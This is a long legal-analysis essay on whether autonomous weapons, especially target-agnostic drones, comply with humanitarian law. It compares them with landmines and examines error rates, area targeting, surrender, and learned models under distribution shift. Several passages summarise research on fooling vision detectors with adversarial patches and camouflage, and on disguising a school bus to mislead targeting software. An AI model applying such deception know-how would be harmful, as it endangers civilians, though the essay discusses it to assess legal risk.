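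In her 2015 article, Crootof argues from current practice that autonomous weapons cannot be unlawful as a class. Israel's Harpy searches for enemy radars and attacks them, and whoever launches it does not know which radars it will find. Many navies have close-range defences that can shoot down missiles without waiting for a human command. Armies were using such weapons lawfully, and few people had objected. Anderson, writing a year later, says that truly autonomous weapons did not yet exist, because a person can in principle override these systems. But he grants that they can act so fast that the operator's role may be more "decorative" than real. Like Crootof, he considers them lawful, and he says that nobody seriously disputes this.

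Schmitt (2013) makes the legal version of this argument, complaining that people debating new weapons keep confusing unlawful weapons with unlawful uses of lawful ones. Crootof quotes his point that some battlefields contain no civilians, so a weapon that cannot distinguish between people may still have lawful uses. Schmitt's example is the Gulf War of 1990–91, when Iraq fired notoriously inaccurate Scud missiles at troops in the empty desert.

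This is a good answer to anyone who says that no autonomous weapon can ever be lawful, but a much weaker one to the ICRC's present proposal, because the weapons on Crootof's list that armies run without human approval attack radars, missiles, aircraft and ships. Crootof saw this gap and wrote that a better legal argument against autonomous weapons would focus on whether they can tell active fighters from wounded ones, since both are present wherever there is fighting. She set that argument aside because it applies only to weapons that target people, but those are the weapons the ICRC wants to ban.

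Acceptance by governments does not prove that a system recognises targets well. Several navies still use the American Aegis system, though Crootof notes that it may have contributed to a US warship's shooting down of Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, which killed all 290 people on board.

The claim that existing law suffices also depends on reviews that outsiders rarely see. In 2018 Crootof reported that most states did not publicly acknowledge reviewing new weapons. Critics called the reviews perfunctory and said governments could avoid them by presenting a new weapon as a minor change to an approved one. A software update that changes how a drone recognises people would be very easy to present that way.

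### Recognising a person and judging one

Whether machines can discriminate depends on what they have to tell apart. Objects are easiest to identify when their physical signature is closely tied to their military role. The Harpy homes in on radar emissions, which a civilian on foot does not produce. Naval defences assess an incoming object's speed and course. Britain's Brimstone missile compares radar returns with a stored signature and rejects those that do not match. States relied on the same kind of ability when they exempted some sensor-fuzed munitions from the cluster munitions ban. Lorries are harder to identify as military because armies and civilians drive the same models.

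To discriminate among people, a machine would have to detect a person, work out whether that person is a fighter, and judge whether the law allows attacking them at that moment.

Machines have been able to detect people for years. Press coverage from 2010, which Crootof cites, reported that a South Korean gun tower could lock on to a "human-sized target" in pitch darkness at up to 1.36 miles (about 2.2 kilometres), but that description fits a shepherd as well as a soldier. Another South Korean sentry gun, the SGR-A1, reportedly treats everyone its sensors detect in the demilitarised zone as an enemy, because entry is forbidden. It therefore classifies people as enemies by their location alone. It also reportedly calls on people to surrender, watches for signs that they are doing so, and consults a human supervisor before it reacts.

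Identifying fighters is much harder, and the evidence on it is poor. Crootof wrote in 2015 that most people agreed machines could not yet tell combatants from civilians. The roboticist Ronald Arkin had suggested in 2012 that they might manage it in as little as ten years, while another roboticist, Noel Sharkey, doubted that they ever would. Arkin's earliest date has passed, and Choussat judged in July 2026 that telling friend from enemy still takes a human, but gave no test results. Even a machine that could recognise its own side's troops might take every civilian for an enemy.

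Measurements are needed to show that machines can discriminate, and neither Anderson nor Crootof bases the argument on any. A useful test would report how many of the lawful targets in view the weapon struck, and how many of the protected people and objects. It would give separate results for vehicles and people, and would include smoke, partial cover and an enemy trying to deceive the software. The share of drones that hit something doesn't measure discrimination, because it counts a drone that hits the wrong person as a success. Even good results would hold only for conditions like those of the test.

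Better recognition may not solve the separate problem of judging a person's legal status. A wounded soldier wears the same uniform as a healthy one, so software that recognised enemy uniforms perfectly would select both.

### How much discrimination helps

As an invented example of what even imperfect recognition could achieve, suppose a weapon sees each person in an area once and strikes 95 per cent of the fighters and 5 per cent of the civilians.

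If an autonomous weapon strikes 95 per cent of fighters and 5 per cent of civilians, the civilian share of its strikes depends on who is in the area. Among 900 fighters and 100 civilians, it would strike 855 fighters and 5 civilians, so 0.6 per cent of its strikes would hit civilians. Among 100 fighters and 900 civilians, it would strike 95 fighters and 45 civilians, and the civilian share would rise to 32 per cent. A weapon that does not distinguish fighters from civilians would strike everyone in both areas.

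| People in the area | Weapon | Fighters struck | Civilians struck | Civilian share of strikes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 fighters, 100 civilians | Selective | 855 | 5 | 0.6% |
| 900 fighters, 100 civilians | Target-agnostic | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 100 fighters, 900 civilians | Selective | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 100 fighters, 900 civilians | Target-agnostic | 100 | 900 | 90% |

In the area full of civilians, the selective weapon spares 855 people whom the target-agnostic one would have struck. A pressure plate has no such error rate for engineers to improve, so a regulator who thinks only of mines could easily overlook this benefit. This potential benefit is why Anderson calls a total ban a moral mistake. He thinks there is a duty to get whatever net benefits the technology can offer civilians and soldiers, though he accepts that they may never come.

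But when only the mix of people changes, the same software with the same error rate goes from hitting a civilian in fewer than one strike in a hundred to nearly one in three. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise 95 per cent accuracy in either place. If there were 50 fighters and 950 civilians, about half of all strikes would hit civilians. To bring the proportion of strikes that hit civilians back to 0.6 per cent in the area with 900 civilians, engineers would have to cut the share of civilians struck from 5 per cent to about 0.06 per cent, roughly an eightyfold improvement.

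The assumption that the weapon sees each person only once is also generous. If ten drones pass over the same civilian and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of error, the chance that at least one strikes is about 40 per cent. Real errors are not independent, because a farmer whose spade looks like a rifle may be at risk on every pass while a neighbour with empty hands is safe each time. Still, a test that measures the error rate per look can make a swarm seem much safer than it is.

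On an emptied front line like the first area, the main problem may be strikes on wounded or surrendering fighters rather than on civilians. Suppose 90 of the 900 fighters are wounded or surrendering and the software still classes them as fighters. It would strike about 86 of them and 5 civilians. Improving how the software tells fighters from civilians would not protect those 86, and this is the group Crootof's better argument was about.

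A defender of these weapons can reply, probably rightly, that a competent commander would never use this one among 900 civilians. This fits Schmitt's point that a weapon's limits restrict where armies may use it. But the commander must then know roughly who is in the area before launch and trust that this will not change much before the weapon strikes. A minelayer must make the same kind of forecast over a longer period. Crootof herself concluded in 2015 that armies could not then lawfully send autonomous weapons on long missions or into unknown environments. Even a weapon that can discriminate may therefore need limits on time and place like those in the 1996 mines protocol.

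### A drone set to attack everything

The ability to discriminate makes no difference in a target-agnostic drone, which is set to strike every person it detects. In the example, such a drone belongs in the rows where civilians make up 10 and 90 per cent of those struck.

Progress in recognition will not necessarily drive such drones out of use. Anderson himself writes that indiscriminate autonomous weapons are easier to build than discriminate ones, and probably always will be.

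Anderson sets mines apart because they react without meaningfully targeting anything. A drone that attacks whoever appears can find and pursue people, which a land mine cannot do. But its software is no better than a pressure plate at telling lawful targets from protected people, and Anderson says mines raise concerns about discrimination because of this same failing. His objection is persuasive for weapons that really select their targets, but it gives little reason to exclude such a drone from the comparison.

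Better software could even make the drone user's legal position worse. Attackers must take all feasible precautions. A pressure plate cannot recognise civilians, so a minelayer does not have that precaution available. But if a drone has software that could spare most civilians and its user leaves it off, the user has failed to take a feasible precaution, and could defend that choice only by arguing that nobody in the area needed sparing.

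## Whether a commander may treat a whole area as the target

A commander who argues that nobody in the area had to be spared has made a judgment about a place and a period, not about any particular person. Minelayers routinely make this kind of judgment. Whether a drone's user may do the same depends partly on when the attack takes place, because most of the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions apply to "attacks". It also depends on whether a piece of ground can be the target.

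### When the attack happens

Additional Protocol I defines an attack as any act of violence against the enemy, whether in offence or defence. A soldier with a rifle decides and fires almost at once, so nobody needs to ask whether the decision or the shot is the attack. But when a drone searches an area for half an hour before striking, the violence happens at the strike, long after the last human decision, which was made when someone activated the drone.

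The ICRC holds that each time an autonomous weapon selects and engages a person or object, its user makes a separate attack, and that each of these attacks begins at activation. If a drone strikes three times, its user has made three attacks that all began when the drone was activated. The reason for counting from activation is that if an attack began only at the strike, the legal judgement would have to be made when no human was in a position to make it.

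The user must therefore judge every possible strike in advance, whoever or whatever may trigger it, across the whole area and the whole period, allowing for reasonably foreseeable changes. Suppose the search area contains a trench and a farm track. If a farmer might well come along the track in the next half hour, and the drone would attack the farmer, the user has to redraw the area or keep the drone on the ground, even if they are sure about the trench.

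The ICRC finds support in Amended Protocol II, which subjects minelaying to several rules that usually govern attacks. A soldier who places a mine badly can break the rule against indiscriminate use weeks before anyone steps on it. This is good evidence that states will accept a legal judgement made before anyone knows who the victim will be. It is weaker evidence about what "attack" means, because the protocol's drafters referred to placing and using mines and did not call minelaying an attack. They may have written special rules because they doubted that the general ones covered minelaying.

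The United States takes a looser view. *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), its working paper for the CCW's expert group, argues that one firing of a weapon might be only part of an attack, and that activating a weapon might not be an attack. A commander could then treat a day's operation to clear a ridge as one attack and weigh the total expected civilian harm against the total expected military gain. A strike that would be disproportionate by itself might count as proportionate when assessed as part of the operation. Ten states declared something similar about military advantage when they joined Additional Protocol I, according to Gaudreau's survey of such declarations.

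The ICRC gives limited support to the idea that a commander may treat a whole area as the target. It would let a commander judge strikes on several radars together if they are part of a plan to destroy a single air-defence system. But it insists that an attack as a whole must be a finite event, and that a commander must judge unrelated strikes separately. Ten soldiers scattered across a field are not obviously a single target.

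Even under the American working paper, a commander must intend to attack only military objectives, rely on functions that select them consistently, and assess before launch whether the risk to civilians would be excessive. The practical difference is that the United States would accept some risk that a strike goes wrong, while the ICRC wants every foreseeable strike to be lawful.

Other experts define the attack as the individual strike. At a workshop held by SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, some participants argued that "every shot is an attack" (SIPRI, 2023). Each new attack requires a new legal assessment and new precautions, so a person would presumably have to be available for every shot. The scholar Jonathan Kwik, cited in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026), argues that this reading practically rules out autonomous weapons. It would also create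 difficulties for the guns that defend ships against missiles, which few people want to ban. A milder view, recorded at a meeting of the CCW's experts (United Nations, 2019), is that human judgement is meaningful only if it comes close in time to the attack. That would allow a strike soon after launch and forbid one many hours later.

Sari's own answer depends on the duty to verify targets. Sari argues that this duty applies to the specific person or object the weapon will hit, so nobody can complete it at activation, when there is no specific target yet. Verification means gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding the target's legal status, and confirming that what the weapon is about to hit is that target. With the Israeli Harpy, people decide before launch that hostile air-defence radars are lawful targets and how certain a match must be. The Harpy then detects an emission,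 compares it with a stored library and confirms that the emitter is one of those radars. Sari thinks the law allows a machine to carry out these steps.

Sari also argues that the ICRC's position is inconsistent. If only humans may make the legal determinations, and they have no specific target when they activate the weapon, then no autonomous weapon could ever be lawful, which the ICRC does not believe. The ICRC could reply that a user who has made sure that only enemy tanks can trigger a strike has, in effect, verified each tank. That reply seems good enough for tanks and radars, but it works much less well for people, whose status can change after the user has checked.

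Although Sari would let machines do more than the ICRC would, a target-agnostic drone is hard to justify on Sari's account too. A match by the Harpy's software confirms a legally relevant fact, that a hostile radar is transmitting, whereas a match by a target-agnostic drone's software confirms only that somebody is there. The user has to rely on knowledge of the area for everything else that would make this person a lawful target.

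### A piece of land as a military objective

The law allows armies to attack land. An object can be a military objective because of its location, and an attacker may seek to destroy, capture or neutralise it. A mountain pass that the enemy needs is a typical example. Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Spain and the United Kingdom declared, on joining Additional Protocol I, that "a specific area of land" can be a military objective. Gaudreau finds this reasonable but adds that the area must be limited in size and that the idea applies only in war zones.

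Under this doctrine, an army can lawfully mine a pass before any enemy reaches it, or shell an empty crossroads to stop movement at night. The target is the ground, which the army aims to deny to the enemy.

The United States extends the reasoning to autonomous weapons. Its working paper describes a commander who expects a tank attack and lays anti-tank mines at a mountain pass with no particular tank in mind. It then suggests that a commander could deploy an autonomous weapon against an area that is itself a military objective, for example to divert enemy forces from it.

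Which legal test applies depends on whether a commander may treat a whole area as the target. If the targets are the people in the area, the commander needs grounds for thinking that each of them may lawfully be attacked. Treating the ground as the target makes a farmer who dies on it incidental harm, which the law tolerates unless it is excessive. The commander then faces a question about proportionality instead of one about distinction, and it is far easier to answer where few civilians are likely to appear.

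The best argument for letting a commander treat a whole area as the target is that armies already do so with cruder weapons. The American paper argues that a system able to target enemy forces entering an area could be more discriminate than a marked minefield or artillery fire, and that the law might even favour its use as a precaution. This is persuasive for a system that picks out enemy forces, but not for a target-agnostic drone, which attacks anybody. Such a drone searches for people in the area, whereas someone crossing a shelled crossroads may get through between shells.

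The definition of a military objective that the eight states were interpreting also presents a difficulty, because it begins with the words "in so far as objects are concerned". Calling a hill a military objective settles whether an army may shell, mine or occupy it, but not the status of a shepherd standing on it.

It is also unclear whether such a drone attacks ground at all. A shell damages the road whether or not anyone is using it, while a drone with people as its target profile does not damage the road. A mine doesn't either until somebody steps on it, so this alone cannot distinguish the drone from a mine. But a minefield denies ground mainly as an obstacle. Soldiers who know about it go around it, and those who turn back at the edge survive. A commander who only wanted to keep the enemy off a pass would not need a drone that pursues people leaving it. If the drone pursues them anyway,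 its user is attacking people and should have to meet the rules on attacking people. States have not settled the point, but this seems the better view.

The size of the area also matters, but no treaty sets a maximum for a "specific area", and a drone's range gives its user a reason to define the area broadly. The whole of a pass a few hundred metres wide may matter to the enemy, but a square two kilometres across probably contains fields and woods that contribute nothing to anyone's operations. The drone's ability to search them does not make them military objectives. The ICRC would avoid the problem by restricting autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. That would exclude a hill, which is an objective only by location and can lose that status when the fighting moves on.

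### Separate positions and free-fire zones

Additional Protocol I also limits how commanders may group targets. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) explains that an attack is indiscriminate if it is "not directed at a specific military objective". Participants in SIPRI's workshop disagreed about what "specific" requires. Some thought the user need only foresee what kind of target the weapon will engage, while others thought the user must also foresee when and where. The United States considers a known target profile and a known area sufficient. Even under that more lenient standard, the profile must describe something military. Several of the experts cited a system that "targets everything that moves" as an example of a weapon that would be indiscriminate by nature.

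Amended Protocol II prohibits mine users from treating separate military objectives in a town or village as one. The rule comes from Additional Protocol I's ban on area bombardment, as Crimes of War describes it. A commander who draws one search area around a village because there is a mortar at each end has treated the village as a single target.

A defender of the drone could object that the rule was meant for bombs, which land between the targets, whereas a drone hits only what it is set to hit. That is a fair defence of a drone that recognises mortars, but not of a target-agnostic one, which would attack the villagers between them. This particular rule does not apply in open country with no concentration of civilians, so a commander there could draw one area around several trenches without breaking it.

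Commanders have sometimes declared free-fire zones, in which they treat anyone who remains after a certain time as hostile. Additional Protocol I makes no exception to civilian protection for such zones. Civilians lose that protection by taking a direct part in the fighting, and someone who stays behind to look after a parent or livestock has not done so.

International judges have rejected similar reasoning. Sari cites the appeal of Dragomir Milošević, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo. The judges did not accept that the character of a zone could make attacks within it lawful, and held that attackers had to distinguish civilians from combatants case by case. In an earlier judgment on the shelling of the Old Town of Dubrovnik, the judges looked for credible intelligence that the specific target was military and found none.

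Both cases concerned cities full of people, so they do not decide what a commander may do in a nearly empty field. They do rule out treating people as soldiers just because they are inside a zone. A warning can still be useful, because people may leave, and the commander may then have better reason to think that those who remain are soldiers. A person's presence in the zone is then evidence of their status, and the commander has to keep checking that it still holds.

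### The emptied front line

The strongest argument that a target-agnostic drone is lawful on an emptied front line is about evidence. On this argument, the civilians have left and both armies watch the ground constantly, so anyone moving there is almost certainly a soldier.

The law does not require a commander to be certain that a target is lawful, and states differ on how sure the commander must be. Sari reports that Norway requires it to be more likely than not that the target is lawful, while France and Spain require reasonable certainty. The United States requires a good-faith belief based on more than speculation, and its manual adds that being a male of military age is not enough to make someone a target. A commander who had watched a trench all morning and seen only uniformed soldiers could probably meet any of these standards for the people in that trench.

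France and Britain also declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only where there is substantial doubt, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect the troops. Gaudreau objects that the presumption exists to put civilians before the safety of troops. Gaudreau would judge people by their conduct, location and appearance together. Once a target-agnostic drone is searching, its user can judge people only by their location.

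Experience in Ukraine shows that closeness to the front can be an unreliable sign that an area is empty of civilians. In May 2025 a United Nations commission of inquiry found that Russian drone operators had systematically attacked civilians along the Dnipro river in Kherson province, and that they had struck ambulances. The finding shows that people go on living, driving and calling ambulances within drone range of the front. It doesn't show what mistakes software makes, because those drones had human pilots who could see their victims. Kherson is a city, and the ground near Bakhmut, where Ukrainian drones reportedly attacked on their own in 2024, was presumably much emptier. But a commander cannot tell a populated area from an empty one by its distance from the enemy, so somebody has to look.

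A legal standard that lets the attacker judge whether an area is empty will protect civilians better from some attackers than from others. Craigssmith points out that mistakes on this front mostly kill Ukrainians, which gives Ukraine a reason to be careful that an invading army lacks.

Even if every resident has left, the area will still contain people or things that are not lawful targets. Military medics are protected, and they go where the wounded are, so a successful strike may bring more protected people into the area. A lorry may carry shells towards the front and bring casualties back an hour later.

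### An invented example

Some invented figures show how much depends on the size of the area and the length of the flight. Suppose that protected people enter a stretch of front at a rate of 0.05 per square kilometre per hour, which is one person per square kilometre every twenty hours. A drone searches 4 square kilometres for half an hour. The expected number of entries is

0.05 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.1.

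If people arrive independently, the chance that at least one enters is 1 − e^(−0.1), or about 9.5 per cent. The other rows use the same rate.

| Area | Time | Expected entries | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 30 minutes | 0.025 | 2.5% |
| 4 km² | 30 minutes | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 4 km² | 6 hours | 1.2 | 70% |
| 4 km² | 24 hours | 4.8 | 99% |
| 4 km² | 30 days | 144 | practically certain |

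The expected number is proportional to both area and time, so a commander who halves both cuts it to a quarter. Thirty days is Amended Protocol II's limit for most scattered anti-personnel mines. Not all of the 144 people would step on a mine, but a drone searching the whole area might find nearly all of these people.

The table also shows why old reconnaissance is dangerous. If the user last looked at the area six hours before launch, the expected number of protected people who entered before the drone took off is 1.2, although some may have left again. Risk also builds up over repeated flights. Ten separate half-hour flights over the same ground give one expected entry and a 63 per cent chance of at least one, even though each flight looks fairly safe by itself. This is one reason to limit the number of missions or strikes as well as the length of each.

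Whether 9.5 per cent is low enough depends on how the earlier disagreement about attacks is resolved. SIPRI notes that the law sets no maximum failure rate and that it is unclear how much uncertainty is allowed. Under the ICRC's approach, a commander who foresees a nearly one in ten chance that a protected person will enter the search area can hardly be satisfied that every possible strike will be lawful. Under the American approach, the commander could weigh an expected loss of at most 0.1 civilians against the military gain, and might well go ahead.

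The least reliable number in the calculation is the rate at which people enter the area. If they enter a hundred times as often, as they might on the edge of a village, the drone would encounter ten of them in the same half-hour flight. Limiting flight time enough to offset an error of that size would make the drone useless.

### The wounded and those who surrender

The calculation counts only people who enter the area after activation. Suppose three wounded soldiers are already lying in a trench there. Cutting the flight from thirty minutes to ten does not reduce their number. A smaller area would help only if it excluded the trench, and a commander shrinking the area will usually draw it more tightly around the enemy's position, where the wounded are. The drone's own strikes may also wound more soldiers.

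Surrender raises a similar problem. In May 2023 a Russian soldier in a trench near Bakhmut signaled to a Ukrainian drone overhead that he wanted to surrender. Its operators saw him on their video feed, dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and led him to Ukrainian lines. The Wall Street Journal later published an account with footage. His gestures saved him because the operators were watching. If the drone had had no video link and no software to detect such gestures, nobody would have known he had made them.

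Additional Protocol I protects anyone who is recognised, or in the circumstances should be recognised, as hors de combat. The drone's user has put a camera over the trench but has arranged for neither a person nor a program to look for signs of surrender. It is hard to see why that choice should improve the user's legal position. A defender of the drone could argue that nobody should have recognised a surrender that nobody saw. Gunners rely on much the same reasoning when a shell lands on a man who had raised his hands out of their sight, but they have no camera over the trench.

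The rule against denying quarter, or fighting so as to leave no survivors, may also apply. An order to take no prisoners plainly breaks it. Launching one drone is not such an order, since a single explosive charge may leave survivors, who could then surrender. Sending ten drones over the same trench to strike every person they detect comes much closer, because the later drones will attack people the earlier ones wounded. The ICRC holds that drones unable to recognise surrender or injury would violate the rule particularly when an army used them in swarms or otherwise at scale, because it could expect repeated strikes on soldiers already hors de combat. Much would depend on what the commander expected. A commander who foresaw that everyone in the trench would die, including anyone who tried to surrender, would have little defence, even if there were no civilians within ten kilometres.

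## What changes when the weapon moves, classifies and learns

A commander must forecast both who will enter an area and what the weapon will do when they arrive. The second forecast is easy with a mine, but Castellanos-Jankiewicz doubts that anyone can fully make it for adaptive systems, meaning weapons that select targets using a learned model, especially one that can change after activation. If that is right, rules based on mine law would be too weak for these systems, because states wrote mine law's limits on place and time for weapons whose behaviour the user already knew.

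Drones also differ from mines in ways that have nothing to do with learning, and some of those differences make them safer for civilians.

### Movement

A mine harms only people who come to it, but a drone can search for people and follow them if they run. This makes the drone more dangerous to civilians. A family that stays indoors is safe from a mine in the road, but a drone searching the village may find them when they step into the yard. Many mines lie for years without anyone stepping on them, while a target-agnostic drone over an inhabited place will probably find somebody on its first flight.

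Civilians also can't learn which areas to avoid when the weapon is a drone. Villagers often discover an unfenced, unmapped minefield after the first accident and avoid it from then on, but they learn very little from a drone strike, since the next drone may search a different field. This too makes the drone more dangerous than a mine, though only while it is flying or waiting to strike.

For civilians, the drone's great advantage over the landmine is that it stays active for only a short time. That advantage shrinks if an army launches new drones over the same ground every day, and disappears if the drone can land and wait for weeks.

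Recall could also make a drone safer than any ordinary mine, because an operator watching the video could call off a strike on a bus. The ICRC wants users to be able to supervise autonomous weapons and deactivate them in time. For weapons that don't allow this, it wants a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism with a back-up, much as the 1996 protocol requires for scattered anti-personnel mines. It also argues that the duty to take precautions may require an army with a choice of autonomous weapons to use one it can quickly deactivate. But recall needs a working link, which the drones near Bakhmut lacked, and armies want autonomy at the front largely because the enemy jams links.

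An enemy can also use a drone's communications link to interfere with it. The ICRC lists hacking and false signals among the reasons why autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peacetime. An enemy cannot redirect a buried pressure mine by radio. This vulnerability makes the drone more dangerous, but it is hard to say by how much.

The drone's short flight probably matters most where only soldiers remain, and that favours the drone, but searching and pursuit matter more over a village. States could deal with much of this by adapting familiar limits on area and time and adding the ICRC's proposed limit on the number of strikes.

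### Three kinds of trigger

A pressure mine has a fixed physical trigger, a weight that its designer chose and the user can look up. Although age and soil may shift the threshold a little, the user knows what will set off the mine but not who will.

A learned model has no such number. Engineers give it a large set of labelled pictures, and a training program adjusts the model's internal values until its answers mostly match the labels. Nobody writes down a rule for what a tank looks like, and engineers often can't extract one afterwards. Scharre (2023), in notes on the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, writes that deep neural networks often have problems with transparency and explainability.

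If engineers freeze the model before the army uses it, it will normally classify the same picture the same way every time, and in that narrow sense it is as consistent as a pressure plate. But a camera over a battlefield rarely records the same picture twice, and the user cannot list all the pictures that would lead to a strike. So the user doesn't know who will trigger the weapon and has only a rough idea of what will trigger it.

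The third kind of trigger is a model that keeps changing after activation, for example by learning from what its camera records in flight. The model might then give a different answer even for a picture that engineers used in testing, so the test results may no longer describe it by the time the weapon strikes.

### Frozen models in unfamiliar conditions

A frozen model always classifies the same input the same way, but the conditions it operates in keep changing. Engineers call this distribution shift, and *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) distinguishes several forms of it.

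- In a covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes. The tanks are the same, but now there is fog.
- In a label shift, p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays the same. Each civilian car looks as it did before, but there are more of them, which is what made the same software so much more dangerous in the earlier example with 900 civilians.
- In a concept shift, p(x) stays the same while p(y|x) changes. A lorry that carried shells yesterday is carrying wounded soldiers today, and it looks no different.

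More varied training pictures can help with fog. They can't help with the lorry if nothing visible distinguishes the two journeys.

The most relevant measurements come from *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing* (2026), by Stein, Eker and colleagues, most of whom work at the Dutch research organisation TNO. The team trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle without camouflage, then tested it on 303 real photographs of seven of those types with camouflage and 190 photographs of the same seven without. The camouflage was foliage, netting or multi-spectral covering, which is meant to hide a vehicle from other sensors as well as from the eye.

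They scored the detector by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 100 and combines how well it labels vehicles with how well it locates them. It is not the percentage of vehicles recognised. The score fell from 86.6 without camouflage to 56.8 with it. They then used image-editing AI to paint camouflage onto the training photographs, and retrained the detector on a mix of real and edited photographs. As a cruder alternative, they covered parts of the photographs with black bars.

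| Training pictures | No camouflage | All camouflage | Foliage | Netting | Multi-spectral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real, without camouflage | 86.6 | 56.8 | 54.1 | 60.4 | 75.4 |
| 25% with black bars | 87.5 | 62.6 | 58.6 | 68.5 | 71.2 |
| 25% with AI-painted camouflage | 87.7 | 69.9 | 74.2 | 74.8 | 70.9 |
| 50% with camouflage from an AI tuned on real examples | 85.6 | 64.9 | 62.9 | 72.3 | 79.8 |

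The best overall result, 69.9, recovered a little under half of the loss. But the conditions were easy in some respects, because the photographs were mostly close-ups taken from the ground and the vehicles generally remained clearly visible. The scores are averages of three training runs with a single detector, and the test set was small.

The fall of nearly 30 points is also less alarming for civilians than its size suggests, because the detector mainly had trouble telling similar military vehicles apart. Mistaking one enemy howitzer for another is not a legal error, though mistaking a Leopard 2 for a T-90 could kill soldiers on the drone's own side. The study did not measure how often the detector mistakes a tractor or a bus for a tank, which would matter most legally.

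Deliberate deception can make things worse. *ARMOR* (2026), a study of aerial object detection, measured detectors' confidence on test images with simulated bad weather. A detector with no special defences scored 0.47 out of 1, and patches designed to deceive it cut that to 0.23. One with further training fell from 0.65 to about 0.35. With the study's proposed training method, confidence stayed between 0.48 and 0.66 under attacks that included some designed to get round that method. Confidence is the software's own score, so these figures don't show how often it was wrong.

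Other research suggests that such weaknesses are common. *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (2025) notes that software trained on clear, sunny pictures may struggle in rain, and that a damaged sensor can blur or pixelate the image. Radar has problems too. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) lists unfamiliar imaging conditions, partly hidden targets and electronic jamming among the things radar recognition should be able to handle.

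Civilians are in more danger when software mistakes a civilian object for a target than when it fails to recognize a real target. Camouflage mostly makes software miss or mislabel real targets, which wastes drones but need not kill civilians. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, gives an example of the more dangerous error, in which someone alters a school bus so that a system takes it for a military transport. Camouflage can also make this error more likely, because a commander whose drones keep missing disguised tanks may ask for software that strikes on a weaker match, which would also strike more tractors.

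A drone could be made to hold fire when a picture is too unlike its training data. Like the 1907 rule on anchored mines that break loose, this safeguard would stop the weapon from working outside the conditions its user planned for. But according to the survey of vision models, it is often unrealistic to expect a single threshold to separate familiar pictures from unfamiliar ones. A strict threshold would keep many useful drones from firing, and a loose one would allow some bad strikes. The safeguard also wouldn't protect the lorry full of wounded soldiers, because it looks entirely familiar.

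### Learning after activation

The ICRC objects to autonomous weapons that learn in the field because the law requires users to direct a weapon at a military objective, and they can do so only if they can understand and predict what it will do. If machine learning can change how the weapon functions after an attack has begun, it may apply force in circumstances the user did not foresee. The ICRC compares using a system that nobody can understand or predict to firing blind, and concludes that such a weapon is indiscriminate by nature, so an army could not lawfully use it even in an empty desert.

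The ICRC's view that an attack begins when the user activates the weapon strengthens this argument. If the model changes ten minutes later, the user has in effect approved a different weapon from the one now operating.

In its position paper, the ICRC describes weapons that learn after activation as "potentially" indiscriminate by nature in one place and "likely" so in another. It also says weapons that "incorporate machine learning" are likely to be unpredictable, without limiting this to learning in the field. Read broadly, this would also cover a frozen model, one that stops learning before use. The case against a frozen model is weaker because engineers can at least test the version that the army will use.

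Swarms raise a related problem even if no drone in them learns anything. Because the drones respond to one another, the group may behave in ways nobody specified for any single drone. Suppose designers program each of ten drones to leave any target another drone has claimed and move to the next best match. This works well if there are ten tanks in the area, but if there are only four, six drones will look for weaker matches, and one may choose a tractor that a drone flying alone would have passed over for a tank.

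The ICRC says users could predict the behaviour of complex swarms only as probabilities that depend on what the drones encounter, and it doubts that a commander could reasonably anticipate the effects on that basis. Buchan treats the use of AI-enabled swarms as a method of warfare that states must review in its own right, so approval of one drone would not cover fifty of them working together. The ten quadcopters near Bakhmut were a swarm in this sense only if they responded to one another, and the public accounts don't show whether they did.

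### Two replies

Defenders of these weapons can answer that learning is optional. Engineers can train and test a model, then freeze it before deploying it. The ICRC's argument about learning after activation would then not apply, although its worry about opaque software would remain. A ban on learning after activation might therefore require armies to give up little at present. The published accounts of the drones near Bakhmut and over Zaporizhzhia don't describe any learning in flight.

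Armies may not be content to leave learning off. At a symposium in May 2025, lawyers and engineers discussed an enemy that puts tyres on its tanks so that autonomous weapons no longer recognise them. Andrew McKee and Christina Colclough, two US Army officers, describe the discussion in *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, published by the Lieber Institute at the US Military Academy. They think armies will sometimes need to update their software within hours. A weapon that learned in flight would adapt even faster, so armies will have a motive to switch learning on.

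The other reply is that the law has never required certainty. Charles Trumbull, a former State Department lawyer, argues this in the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025). Circumstances can also change while a long-range conventional weapon is on its way, and that does not make such weapons unlawful.

Trumbull imagines a drone that correctly identifies 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but also attacks one in ten of the school buses it detects. A commander could reduce the risk to children by using it only at night, when they are unlikely to be on a bus, and programming it to stay at least 500 feet (about 150 metres) from schools, where buses are usually parked. The commander still wouldn't know where the drone would strike, but would have much less reason to expect it to kill children.

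*Reliability standards for autonomous weapons* supports this approach by arguing that a system should be called reliable or unreliable only for a given task and user. Mine law already accepts statistical standards, such as the 1996 protocol's failure rates for scattered mines.

This reply seems right for a frozen model used in conditions like those of its tests, but it is much weaker for a model that changes. Trumbull's precautions work because testing revealed that the software may attack school buses, so the commander can keep it away from schools. After further learning, the software might spare buses and attack ambulances, and keeping it away from schools would not prevent that. Trumbull accepts that learning while activated adds further uncertainty.

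Software errors also spread differently from hardware errors. If one fuse in a hundred is faulty, an army that fires a hundred shells can expect about one failure. If a model misclassifies a common type of tractor as a troop carrier, every drone with that model may make the same mistake each time it encounters one. A commander can therefore learn less from an average failure rate for such a weapon than from one for a shell.

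### When an update makes a new weapon

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. Lawyers can examine a mine's design once, and their answer covers every copy until the design or the law changes. Pump Court Chambers' *The weapon that changes after you field it* makes the same point about rifles and shells, and contrasts them with software, where an update to how a system selects or engages targets can make it a new weapon.

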